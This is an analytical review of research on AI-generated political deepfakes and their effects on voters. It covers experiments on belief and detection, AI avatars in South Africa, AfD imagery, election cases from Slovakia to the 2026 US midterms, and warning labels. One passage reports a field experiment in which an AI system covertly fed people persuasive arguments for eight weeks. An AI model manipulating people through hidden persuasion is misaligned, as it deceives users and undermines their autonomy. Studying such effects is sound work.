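In the experiment with invented scandals about Elizabeth Warren, participants who held more sexist views were more likely to believe the scandals, according to Nieman Lab's account of an early draft. Whether the scandal came as video, audio or text made very little difference within either the high-sexism or the low-sexism group, so any effect of sexism on belief was apparently about as strong for text as for a deepfake.

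Barari and colleagues attributed the gap to motivated reasoning about Warren's gender, much as they did with party. But they randomly assigned the format of the scandal, not the participants' sexism, so other differences between participants could explain the gap. In the United States, people with sexist views are more likely to be Republicans, who also believed the scandals more readily.

Party alone could produce such a gap. Suppose 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats believe a scandal, whatever they think of women. If Republicans make up 70% of the high-sexism group and 30% of the low-sexism group, then 54% of the first group and 46% of the second will believe it, an eight-point gap even though sexism has no effect.

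A better test would attribute the same scandal to a man and a woman from the same party and see whether sexist viewers believed it more readily about the woman. This experiment used only scandals about Warren. The researchers also based the scripts on past gaffes, not on stereotypes about women, so the experiment may have missed the effect a deliberately sexist fake could have.

A fake video that fits a stereotype may be easy to believe but change few minds, because viewers who already hold the stereotype learn almost nothing new from it.

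### Spotting fakes of people unlike oneself

Fakes about minorities could also fool an unprejudiced majority audience, if people are worse at spotting fakes of those who don't look like them. *Diverse Misinformation* (Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues, 2022) looked for such differences among 2,016 American social media users. The researchers told participants that the study was about communication styles and showed each of them two ten-second clips. Some of the clips were deepfakes. Participants judged each speaker's age and gender and whether the speaker was white or a person of colour. The researchers explained what deepfakes are only afterwards, and then asked which clips were real.

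Participants accepted 72% of the deepfakes and 75% of the genuine clips as real, so they could barely tell them apart. The researchers scored each group by the correlation between its guesses and the truth, where 0 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. The article reports an overall score of 0.334, but its counts of right and wrong answers give 0.033, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

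| Speaker, as the viewer saw them | Viewers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| White | White | 0.05 |
| Person of colour | White | −0.05 |
| Person of colour | People of colour | 0.09 |
| Aged 18–29 | Aged 18–29 | 0.15 |
| Aged 18–29 | Aged 30–49 | 0.04 |
| Aged 18–29 | Aged 50 or over | −0.02 |

White viewers were slightly better at judging clips of white speakers than clips of people of colour, and viewers of colour were better than white viewers at judging clips of speakers of colour. The researchers compare this to own-race bias, the tendency to recognise faces of one's own race more reliably. They also report that men were better than women at judging clips of men, but the published scores (0.083 and 0.057) are too close to show a real difference in a sample of this size.

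Similarity doesn't explain the results for age, since viewers under 30 did better than viewers aged 30 to 49 even with speakers aged 30 to 49. Younger people may do better because they spend more time on social media. Researchers can't randomly assign a viewer's age or race, so other differences between the groups may account for some of the gaps.

The study is weak evidence about stereotypes. The clips were not political, and the researchers did not examine whether prejudice affected belief or whether the clips changed anyone's views. At most, it suggests that a white audience might find a fake of a minority politician a little harder to detect. Even the best group in the table did not do much better than chance.

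Lovato and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how such blind spots might affect the spread of fakes. In the model, people who have been fooled can fool their contacts, at a rate that depends on the contact's group, and contacts who have not been fooled can correct them. People with many contacts are less likely to be fooled when those contacts come from both groups, because some will spot fakes that others miss. People with few contacts are more likely to be fooled if those contacts are mixed, because they are exposed to more kinds of fakes. The model assumes that contacts correct each other, which the survey did not test.

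### A presenter who looks like the audience

Campaigns can also use AI to invent supporters. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, AI-made images appeared to show Donald Trump surrounded by African American supporters. Fakes that flatter a candidate or cause are sometimes called softfakes.

The Cape Independence movement wants the Western Cape province to secede from South Africa, and its support comes largely from the White minority. Groups in the movement began publishing ads with AI-generated avatars of non-White supporters. In *Synthetic Diversity*, Wack and Parry (2025) tested this tactic in South Africa.

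The researchers recreated one of the ads with a White avatar, a Black avatar and an avatar from the mixed-ancestry community that South Africa officially classes as a separate group. All three were men reciting the same script in front of a blue background. The final sample had 875 people from the Western Cape, of whom 441 were Black and 151 were White. Participants were randomly assigned to see one of the avatars or, in the control group, no video.

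Afterwards, participants rated how warmly they felt towards the movement from 0 to 100 and estimated how many of every 100 residents of the province would vote for it. In the control group, average warmth was 65 among White participants and 31 among Black participants, so the movement had many Black voters to win over.

Black participants who saw the Black avatar gave higher estimates of the movement's public support than Black participants who saw another avatar. Judging by the spread of answers in the whole sample, the difference was about seven in every 100 residents, with a margin of error of about six. They also felt about seven points warmer towards the movement, but that difference could be chance because its margin of error was about eight.

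The differences in the other main comparisons were smaller and not statistically significant. The Black avatar did not reliably outperform the White one among Black and White participants together, and sharing the avatar's ethnicity did not reliably matter across the whole sample. One significant result in six comparisons is not strong evidence. If the avatars had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance of at least one significant result.

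Wack and Parry found evidence that presenters of the viewer's own ethnicity increase perceived public support, but only among Black participants. Their data don't justify their broader conclusion that such presenters increase both personal support and perceived public support. The study was also too small to detect slight effects reliably.

A change in perceived support could still matter politically, because people may be more willing to back a cause when they think others like them already do. But perceived support can change without viewers holding a stereotype. A Black advocate for a mostly White movement may be persuasive because viewers don't expect him to support it.

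The effect also did not clearly depend on hiding the use of AI. Half of the videos carried a notice that they were made with AI tools, but the notice made no detectable difference, and on average participants thought it fairly likely that the video was AI-generated. The experiment had no human presenter for comparison, so a Black actor might have had the same effect. AI's advantage may be that a movement with few Black supporters doesn't have to find one willing to appear.

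### AI-made scenes of migrants

The far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) makes heavy use of AI-generated scenes of migrants. In March 2023, AfD member of parliament Norbert Kleinwächter posted an AI-generated image that presented migrants as a public threat, according to *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025), a report by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism. In March 2024, the AfD politician Maximilian Krah posted a TikTok video with an AI-generated image of an endless crowd of migrants on a country path, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Aesthetics and the Politics of the German Far-Right* (2025).

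During the campaign for Germany's February 2025 election, the AfD's AI visuals often showed migrants as threatening, dark-skinned men. EDMO's *How the European far right is using AI-generated content to engage voters* contrasts these with an image of a blond child among Christmas lights, which alluded to the attack on Magdeburg's Christmas market two months before the election. Democracy Reporting International found similar images of migrants on AfD Facebook pages of all sizes, rarely labelled as AI-generated.

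Kruschinski and Votta (2026), in *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI*, measured how common such material was. They collected all 68,994 Facebook and Instagram posts from accounts linked to 37 parties in the four weeks before the election. Software flagged images that might be AI-generated, and trained coders checked them. The software missed some AI-generated images, so the true numbers are probably higher.

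| | AfD | Other major parties | Minor parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with AI visuals | 7.0% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| Of those, realistic in style | 81% | 53% | 66% |
| Of those, labelled as AI | 4% | 37% | 4% |
| Of those, showing people as criminals or illegal migrants | 6.8% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Of those, videos | 9% | 18% | 3% |

The AfD accounted for about 34 of the roughly 39 posts that portrayed people as criminals or illegal migrants. These were a small part of its 497 AI posts, 63% of which showed ordinary citizens. Some posts were about welfare rather than crime. In one, the AfD group in Baden-Württemberg's parliament complained that refugees would receive more than Germans.

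Most of the AI posts were still images, so they are only indirect evidence about video. AI is useful to these campaigns because it can illustrate claims for which there may be no real pictures. ISD's *Generative AI and the German far right* makes this point about crimes by migrants. Far-right accounts elsewhere have also used AI this way. The Irish Examiner's *How the far right is weaponising AI-generated content in Europe* describes a British image of bearded men in Islamic dress outside parliament, one of them waving a knife behind a crying child.

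AI images can also discredit someone who contradicts the stereotype. New Lines Magazine's *How AI Became the Far Right's Newest Weapon Against Refugees* describes Mohammed, a refugee in Germany whom the press had photographed after an act that won him praise. Within days, people were sharing AI-altered versions of the photograph with false backgrounds, along with other AI-made images of him. Some users began to doubt that the event had happened.

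### What such scenes do to viewers

In the German data, posts with AI visuals got about 34% more likes, comments and shares than other posts. This does not show that AI caused the difference, since those posts may also have had more provocative subjects. These counts also don't measure whether anyone changed their opinion.

Kulic, Clerici and colleagues come closer to a causal test in *Refugee Characteristics and Public Attitudes* (2026). They used the image generator Midjourney to make pictures of refugees that varied in sex, ethnicity, religion, clothing, setting and whether children were present. In 2024 and 2025 they showed 2,000 Italians two randomly chosen pictures each and asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they favoured accepting the asylum requests of the people in each picture.

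Support was 0.27 points higher when the group included children, and 0.16 points higher when it included women, than when it contained only men. These differences equal 3 and 1.8 points on a 0-to-100 scale, not far from the effect of a typical campaign ad on a candidate's rating. Ethnicity made no reliable difference. Pictures of Muslims received 0.09 points less support, which was barely significant, but the article's abstract reports no significant effect of religion.

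The researchers also adjusted for how vulnerable participants thought the people in the pictures looked. This probably hides part of the pictures' effect, because looking vulnerable may be how children win support.

These results show that the choice of whom to depict can slightly change support for the people depicted. They do not show that the pictures changed views of refugees in general, because participants judged only the people pictured. The experiment also lacked a comparison group that saw no picture, and it did not use violent scenes like those in far-right posts.

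An experiment outside politics suggests that AI-made images can affect judgements of people who do not appear in them. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), people who had seen AI-generated faces gave lower evaluations to real job candidates. Other raters found the AI-generated faces far more attractive than real ones. Retouched photographs had no clear effect. However, the study concerns looks, and comparing people with unusually beautiful faces is a different process from learning to fear a group.

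A few images may also not change views of migrants much, because attitudes to immigration tend to be stable. *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes* (2024) reports that people accepted corrected facts about immigrants' behaviour but then changed their standard of acceptable behaviour to justify the view they already held. Invented scenes may have little effect too, though a frightening picture could work differently from a statistic.

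Seeing one or two pictures in a survey is also very different from being exposed to a campaign. AfD accounts published nearly 500 AI posts in four weeks, and small effects could add up for someone who saw many of them. But the people who saw the most were probably the party's own followers, many of whom would already have been hostile to migrants.

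## Have synthetic videos swayed real elections?

No researcher has yet shown that a synthetic video changed an election result. But several elections are often cited as examples of the danger, and in 2026 Hungary's governing party and US Republicans used synthetic video on a much larger scale than earlier campaigns had. To judge any of these cases, researchers have to estimate how people would have voted without the fakes.

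Commentators usually compare the last polls before a fake appeared with later polls or with the result. But other events happen in the same days, and every poll has a random error because it covers only a sample of voters. If two parties have shares *a* and *b* in a random sample of *n* people, the margin of error of the lead between them is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²) ÷ *n*)

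For two parties near 20% in a poll of 1,000 people, this comes to about 3.9 percentage points. Real polls usually have a larger error, because the people who agree to answer are not a perfectly random sample.

### Slovakia, 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a deepfake audio recording began to spread on Facebook and TikTok. In it, voices resembling Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the investigative journalist Monika Tódová discussed rigging the election by buying votes from the Roma minority. The recording appeared during the 48-hour campaign moratorium before the vote, which made it hard for parties and the media to respond.

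Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026) report in *Synthetic Influence* that the clip was shared thousands of times, and they see its impact in the election result. In the final week, one pollster had Smer, Robert Fico's party, 1.5 points ahead of Progressive Slovakia, and another had it 0.5 points ahead. Smer won by 4.9 points, 22.9% to 18%.

The lead therefore grew by 3.4 or 4.4 points, depending on the poll. With samples of about 1,000, sampling error alone could produce the smaller increase and nearly the larger one. The main exit polls on election night put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead. Exit polls question people who have just voted, so later events couldn't have changed those votes, and the polls must have understated Smer's lead by several points. The polls before the election may have done the same.

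The size of the supposed effect is also hard to believe. Widening the gap by 3.4 points would have required about 50,000 of the roughly 3 million voters (1.7%) to switch directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or twice as many to leave Progressive Slovakia for other parties. Nobody knows how many voters heard the recording, and many who did may never have considered voting for Šimečka.

None of this rules out an effect. The recording came out after the last polls, so no opinion data can separate its influence from that of everything else in the final two days.

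### From the 2024 US campaign to Canada

During the 2024 US presidential election, Donald Trump reposted AI-generated images suggesting that Taylor Swift's fans supported him, and a fabricated video used an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to make her call herself a "deep state puppet". But Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, concludes that AI did not play an outsized part in that year's misinformation, most of which still relied on staged images or real ones with false descriptions.

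About half of the cases from that period that the Knight First Amendment Institute reviewed in *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* involved no intent to deceive. A California candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and an Arizona news organisation made deepfakes to teach people how easy they are to make. The number of deepfakes in an election is therefore a poor guide to how much deception took place.

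Germany's February 2025 election could support either answer. The far-right AfD used AI imagery far more than its main rivals, and its share of the vote doubled to about 21%. One synthetic video, which co-leader Alice Weidel shared with a caption about how beautiful Germany used to be, has had more than 730,000 views. But a Russian-backed network of about 700 fake profiles also spread AI-generated images and videos attacking Friedrich Merz, the conservative candidate for chancellor, and he won. Immigration and a weak economy dominated the campaign, and either could explain much more of the result than synthetic media.

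Canada voted two months later. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* used detection software to look for AI-generated images in 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. The software flagged 5.86% of the election-related images. Right-leaning accounts shared such images about twice as often as left-leaning ones (8.66% of their images against 4.42%). Most of the flagged images were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and the harmful ones received only 0.12% of all views on X.

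The prevalence figure depends heavily on the software. If it wrongly flagged just 2% of genuine images, about a third of the images it flagged would be real. The figure for views matters more for elections, and only a very large error would make it worrying. However, the study covered still images on three platforms, so harmful videos on TikTok or in private messages could have reached more people. It also measured exposure, not votes. The study mainly shows that a campaign can contain many synthetic images without voters seeing many harmful ones.

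### Ireland, 2025

Catherine Connolly, a left-wing independent, was the front-runner in Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025. During the campaign, an AI-generated TikTok video showed her saying, "I love money, the banks, and Hamas." Three days before the vote, a more serious fake appeared, in which she seemed to announce her withdrawal. This was plausible because another candidate, Jim Gavin, had withdrawn earlier that month.

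Demény and colleagues describe the video as widespread and report considerable confusion among Connolly's supporters, but they give no audience figure. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed it. Connolly's support in the polls had risen through October to 44% on the 21st, but was 40% in a poll published on the 23rd.

A 4-point drop is within the margin of error, about 4.3 points, for comparing two polls of about 1,000 people each. Some people in the second poll may also have answered before the video appeared, since interviews take time. The Irish Examiner, which Demény and colleagues cite for the 40% figure, reported the same poll under a headline about Connolly extending her lead. Her share can fall while her lead grows if her rival's share falls further, or if two pollsters treat undecided voters differently.

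Connolly then won 63.36% of first-preference votes, more than 30 points ahead of the runner-up, Heather Humphreys. That margin was too large for the fake to have changed the winner. The result does not mean she gained 23 points in a day, because polls often include undecided people, while the official percentage covers only valid votes.

The video could still have cost Connolly some votes. Unlike most political deepfakes, it could work by convincing her supporters that voting for her was pointless, without lowering anyone's opinion of her. But supporters who saw a correction or kept following the news had no reason to change their vote. A fake that depends entirely on a false fact is probably easier to undo than one that leaves viewers with a bad feeling about a candidate.

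### Hungary, 2026

The fakes in Slovakia and Ireland came from outside the main campaigns, but in Hungary the governing party and its allies made synthetic video a central part of their own campaign. Their main target was Péter Magyar, leader of the opposition party TISZA. The National Resistance Movement (NEM), a pro-government group, published many of the most-viewed videos, which Demény and colleagues catalogued.

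| What the video showed | Who published it | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon-style campaign video | NEM | 28 million |
| A "TISZA Santa Claus" bringing harmful gifts to a family | NEM | 17 million |
| Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, monitoring people who had downloaded TISZA's app | NEM | 10 million |
| Magyar and a colleague dragging a young man from his home to be a soldier | NEM | 10 million |
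| Ursula von der Leyen controlling Magyar as her puppet | Hungarian government | 9.2 million |
| Magyar muttering in a straitjacket | NEM | 7.4 million |
| A girl waiting for her father, whom soldiers capture and execute | Fidesz, the governing party, and its Budapest branch | 1.5 million |
| Magyar announcing pension cuts, in words other people had said | Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's campaign chief | 500,000 |

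The Santa Claus video had 17 million views, but Hungary has only 8.1 million registered voters, so the count must include repeated views. According to Meta's records, the ads carrying the video reached at least 1.9 million different users. Much of the reach came from paid ads, which got past Meta's ban on political ads for long enough to reach hundreds of thousands of users at a time.

Few of these videos could have fooled an attentive viewer. Nobody would take the puppet or Santa Claus for news footage, and Prime Minister Viktor Orbán told his followers that one of the videos he posted was AI-made. The pension video could have fooled people because it made Magyar appear to propose a policy in a believable setting. Magyar said he would file a criminal complaint over it.

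In late March 2026, the research institute Political Capital commissioned a telephone survey of 1,000 Hungarian adults. 73% said they had seen political videos on social media that they believed were AI-made, and 37% said they had taken a video for real and later learned that it was not. The second figure may refer only to people who had seen such videos, in which case it equals about 27% of all adults. Either way, it excludes anyone who was still fooled at the time of the interview, and it does not measure whether the videos changed anyone's opinion of Magyar.

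In the survey, 88% of TISZA's supporters and 53% of Fidesz's also said they had seen AI-made political videos. TISZA's supporters may have seen more of them, or Fidesz's may have been less likely to notice that the videos were AI-made. A Fidesz supporter who thought the videos were genuine could have become more hostile to Magyar, while a TISZA supporter who recognised them as AI-made might have become angrier with the government.

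TISZA won the election on 12 April 2026 by a wide margin, ending Orbán's 16 years in power. The videos did not prevent Fidesz's defeat, but the party might have lost more heavily without them. They may instead have lost the party votes, as 90% of those surveyed considered such videos unacceptable in politics. But this is weak evidence of a backlash, because voters tolerate many things they dislike in the party they support.

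During the campaign, two Facebook pages of unknown origin ran a total of 473 ads with AI-generated videos about the horrors of war, aimed only at one constituency near Budapest with about 76,000 eligible voters. Four of the videos had between 182,000 and 210,000 plays each. Comparing the change in Fidesz's vote there with the change in similar constituencies that did not get the ads would be a better test of the videos' effect. But Demény and colleagues found other deceptive tactics in the same constituency, all helping the same Fidesz candidate, so even a clear difference would not show that the videos caused it.

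### The 2026 US midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project estimates that American campaigns spent $50,000 on AI-made ads in 2024. In 2026, spending on the ads it identified reached about $20 million by May, just under $80 million by early September and $137 million by 11 October. After the election, Deck (2026) put the total at $187 million in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* and reported that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

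These figures are minimums, because Wesleyan Media Project researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for AI visuals themselves, so they probably missed ads in which AI played a subtle part. As of early September, 69% of the ads they had found had no AI disclaimer. The total is not a count of deepfakes, since it includes ads that AI only enhanced.

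The best-known target was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. In March, Senate Republicans published a video of an AI-generated Talarico reading out his real social media posts. In June, a conservative group called Citizens for Sanity released six AI ads mocking him. One showed him in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about changing children's gender. Another showed him as a dishevelled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary". According to Tuquero, the ads gained about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, a count that includes repeat views by the same person.

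Some of these ads distorted real statements. Talarico had said the southern border should have a welcome mat in front and a lock on the door, and one ad showed him rolling out the mat to cheers from armed men. This may be more effective than pure invention, because viewers who check the claim will find that he did talk about a welcome mat. It also makes the effect of the AI harder to isolate, since his opponent, Ken Paxton, had already used the quotation without the lock in ordinary attacks.

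Talarico used the fakes in his own advertising. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes an ad in which he walks among television sets playing the attacks and denies them one by one. Another of his ads carried the line "Made by humans, not AI." Many voters therefore saw the fakes together with his replies, and the result reflects both.

*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) counts Talarico among the candidates whom deepfakes targeted most. He won, becoming the first Democrat Texans had elected to the Senate since 1988. Republican strategists told NPR, which published the review, that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had much left to try.

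The headline's conclusion is stronger than the results support. Republicans suffered heavy losses up and down the ballot, as the president's party often does in midterm elections, and would probably have lost many of these races even without AI. Campaigns also tend to spend on races they fear losing, so the targets of AI ads could win more often than other candidates even if the ads hurt them.

The amount of other advertising in Texas makes the problem worse. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) reports that advertisers spent more than $112 million on the Texas Senate race between 8 and 27 September. Paxton spent almost nothing, and outside groups accounted for 82.5% of the total. An AI ad was one of many messages a Texan might see in a day.

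Republicans and their allies used AI in other states too. Solender describes ads in Georgia that showed Senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments, and one in Michigan that placed the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed in a fake family photograph with four women in niqabs. Zach Dembo, a congressional candidate in Kentucky, objected that he had expected opponents to lie about his record but not about his appearance.

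The number of ads does make a proper study possible. Television stations serve fixed areas, so neighbouring counties with similar voters sometimes get different ads. Political scientists have used such boundaries to study conventional advertising. If an AI ad aired on one side of a boundary but not the other, its effect could be estimated as:

effect = change in vote share where the ad aired − change in vote share where it did not

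Even this would measure the effect of the whole ad. To find out what AI added, researchers would need to compare places that got the AI ad with places that got a conventional ad making the same accusation.

Voters' own accounts are another source of evidence. In October, Rafferty (2026) reported a poll by Scripps News and Talker Research in *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*. Like the Hungarian figure, this one has errors in both directions. People who never found out that an ad was fake could not report it, while others may have mistaken a conventional ad for an AI one or counted a joke video unrelated to any campaign. Being briefly fooled also need not change a vote, and voters who realise they were fooled might think worse of the ad's sponsor.

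Democrats hoped for such a backlash. In a survey of 1,568 likely voters that Shuham cites, about nine in ten thought it completely unacceptable to use AI to make an opponent say something they never said, even if the ad disclosed it. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that Paxton might have done better to rely on Talarico's real quotations. In the same article, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor warns that a synthetic ad's emotional effect can persist even when voters recognise that the ad is synthetic.

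The June race for mayor of Los Angeles gives slight support to the idea of a backlash. Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, attracted attention with AI videos, while a rival's video ended with a note that it contained no AI. Washington Monthly (2026) called Pratt's performance a "pratfall" but cautioned that one mayoral campaign was too little evidence to judge AI ads in general.

### Two field experiments

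None of these elections had a randomly assigned comparison group. Two recent field experiments did, though they tested other kinds of persuasion.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an AI system's hidden arguments about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need, had about as much effect as a campaign ad. That effect would move an average person from the 50th to about the 51st percentile.

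The other experiment found considerably more movement. From August to December 2024, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Social Media Creators Shape Mass Politics*, recommended five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube to Americans aged 18 to 45. Some creators mostly discussed politics, others mentioned it only occasionally, and others never did. The researchers also paid some randomly chosen participants to follow the creators, with payments tied to regular quizzes on the creators' content.

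Paid participants who followed creators who discussed politics, whether mainly or only occasionally, adopted more liberal policy positions around election time. The mainly political creators influenced views of the parties and vote choice more, but the occasional ones had a larger effect per political video, and participants found them more trustworthy. The effects exceeded those of traditional campaign contact. Participants who followed non-political creators became more conservative, perhaps because the payments kept left-leaning people on social media while right-leaning content was doing well there.

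Both experiments lasted weeks and measured people's attitudes on live political issues. The AI system gave people arguments they had not asked to hear, whereas the creators became familiar over months and mixed politics with other content. An anonymous deepfake is more like the AI system, since it usually comes from a source the viewer has no reason to trust. A deepfake that a trusted creator shares might be more persuasive, but neither experiment tested this. Paying people to watch also probably made them watch more closely than they normally would.

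### Is the alarm overstated?

In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay argue that warnings about generative AI and elections pay too little attention to how hard it is to change votes. More synthetic content does not mean that voters see more falsehoods, because people have limited time and already have more political content than they can watch. Those who seek out false stories tend to be a small group with strong views, and they can already find enough of them. Higher-quality fakes add little when simple edits work well enough.

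Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* similarly argues that AI content must both reach and persuade voters to affect an election. Voters are already overwhelmed with messages, so each new item is a tiny share of what they see. According to the article, AI content could matter more where few other messages circulate, but there is no clear reason why it would outperform genuine content even there. Falsehoods might also increase demand for authentic content.

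Simon and Altay's most striking evidence is an eight-month advertising experiment with 1.7 million persuadable voters during the 2020 US presidential campaign. The ads, which attacked Donald Trump, had no detectable effect on overall turnout. They raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, but the difference between the groups was only just distinguishable from zero. These results weakly suggest that advertising works mainly by encouraging people who already agree with it.

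This evidence has limits. The ads were conventional, and the experiment measured whether people voted, not whom they chose.

The main reply to Simon and Altay is that a small effect can still decide a close race. Demény and colleagues make this argument, contrasting Connolly's landslide with the tight polls in Slovakia. Suppose every voter who changes sides moves from one leading candidate to the other. Then:

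change in the winning margin = 2 × share of voters who see the fake × net share of those viewers who switch

The table gives the change in percentage points. Its lowest rate, 1 in 800, is Kalla and Broockman's estimate for ordinary campaign contact shortly before a general election.

| Viewers who switch | If 20% of voters see the fake | If 50% of voters see the fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 800 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
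| 1 in 100 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 in 20 | 2 | 5 |

At the ordinary rate, a fake that reached a fifth of voters could decide only a race with a margin of about one vote in 2,000 or less. Races that close do occur, but the weather or a broken voting machine could also decide them. To overturn Smer's 4.9-point victory, a recording that half of Slovak voters heard would have needed to change the vote of about one listener in 20. That is possible, but it would make the recording far more effective than any ordinary message researchers have measured near a general election.

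The argument about close races is therefore right in principle, but it is persuasive only if fakes are much more powerful than ads. It is stronger for an attacker who can try many races at once, because someone who releases a fake in each of 100 close contests does not need to know in advance which one will end in a near tie. AI has removed much of the cost of making each video, which used to limit this strategy.

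Another reply is that a fake released on the eve of a vote could do its damage before the effect fades or journalists expose it. The Slovak recording appeared just before the vote, when the moratorium made it harder to respond. Some legislators share this concern. Texas, for instance, bans political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election.

Releasing a fake late also has drawbacks for the attacker. In many countries, a large share of people have already voted by election day. A fake also needs time to spread. The slowed Pelosi clip had more than a million views within about a day, but most videos never get that far. Paying for an audience can speed up the spread, as it did in Hungary, but it also makes the source easier to trace. A scandal may also look suspicious because it comes so late.

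Synthetic videos may affect more than votes. The Reuters Institute article describes weak and indirect effects as conceivable, including on the quality of political debate. Talarico spent part of his campaign denying things he had never said, and Hungarian voters spent months watching an opposition leader in invented scenes. An experiment could measure how much airtime and attention such denials take away from other subjects, which vote totals cannot show.

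## Does telling viewers that a video is fake undo its effect?

Continued influence is the effect that false information still has on people's judgement after they learn it is false. Psychologists knew about it long before deepfakes. For example, evidence can sway jurors even after a judge tells them to disregard it.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) describes theories in which people build a mental model of what happened and a correction leaves a gap in it. For example, someone who learns that a video naming the driver in a hit-and-run was fake no longer knows who was driving. They may keep using the false answer because the gap is uncomfortable and they have no other answer.

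If this is right, a correction should work best when it offers a replacement for the false story. Its timing could matter too, because people who see a warning before the video have not yet formed the false picture that a later fact-check would have to change. A label beside the video falls between the two, but viewers may not notice it.

### Warnings before the video

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky tested warnings in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. The first two experiments used what looked like a secret recording of John Carter, a fictional local official, in a bar. According to the script in *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier version of the article, Carter admits taking a bribe and says the money is in a safety deposit box in Jersey.

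An actor performed the confession, and the researchers made the deepfake by replacing his face with another actor's. A comparison group watched the genuine recording with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words. Some participants first read a specific warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake. In the second experiment, others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist.

Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake. Both scales ran from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The table gives the average ratings in the second experiment.

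| Warning | Carter is guilty: deepfake | Carter is guilty: genuine video | Video is a deepfake: deepfake | Video is a deepfake: genuine video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Generic | 0.73 | 1.49 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 | 1.88 | 0.97 |

The comparison group's guilt rating was −0.29, so the deepfake without a warning raised the rating by 2.43 points. The specific warning removed about 63% of that increase. The generic warning removed about 58%, although it did not make people more likely to call the video fake. It seems to have made them more cautious about relying on video in general, since it also lowered guilt ratings for the genuine confession.

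In the article's first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake. Their average guilt rating was still 0.87, the same as for all 75 and well above the comparison group's −0.40. More than half of the 52 cited the video's content as a reason for thinking Carter guilty.

The third experiment used a fully AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer apologising for eating a burger. Of the 30 people who received a warning and agreed that the video was fake, half still relied on it to conclude that she had eaten the burger.

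These results probably exaggerate how far people rely on videos they know to be fake. The researchers grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together, so they counted people who only suspected a fake as believing the warning. Those people could reasonably think that Carter was "maybe" guilty.

Carter was also a stranger to participants, and distrusting a video probably protects a stranger less than it protects a politician viewers already know. Film audiences judge a character by what happens on screen, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that a fictional deepfake of a fictional man may have confused people about what counted as evidence.

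However, warnings may work less well on better fakes. In all three experiments, people who agreed that the deepfake was fake cited flaws in the video more often than they cited the warning. In the third, 80% mentioned the video and only 20% the warning. If viewers accept a warning mainly because they can see the flaws themselves, they may ignore it when they can't see any.

Spearing and colleagues repeated the test in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run in which a fictional politician called Christian Whittaker comments on the state of the road. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast claiming she saw Whittaker at the wheel. The warning lowered ratings of his guilt by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in the first experiment and about half a standard deviation in the second. In both, people who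 had been warned still thought him guiltier than people who had not seen the video.

The researchers also tried to discredit the witness. A voiceover introduced her to some participants as a respected doctor and to others as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction made the accusation less effective, but it did not strengthen the warning. Even together, the unflattering introduction and the warning only halved the video's effect, compared with showing it with the flattering introduction and no warning.

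The briefing named no other suspect, which would leave the kind of gap the theory describes. Spearing and colleagues did not test this explanation by giving some participants another suspect. They suggest that a warning might work better if it explained why someone made the fake or how others had detected it.

A general warning has done much less when the fake video shows a real politician. In the experiments with fake speeches by Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma, some participants first read tips on questioning news sources and spotting fabricated stories. Petrova reports that the tips had almost no measurable effect. They concerned online news in general, so they may have been too vague to help. Participants also found both speeches hard to believe even without the tips, so the advice to be sceptical added little.

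### Labels on the post

A label appears with the content, and its wording matters. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans one social media post each. Every post contained an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and others saw it with one of several small banners underneath.

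The next table shows how some of the labels affected belief in the post's claim. The last column shows where the average person who saw the label would rank among 100 people who saw the same post without one, from least to most convinced.

| Label | Experiment | Change in belief (standard deviations) | Place among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1 | −0.14 | 44th |
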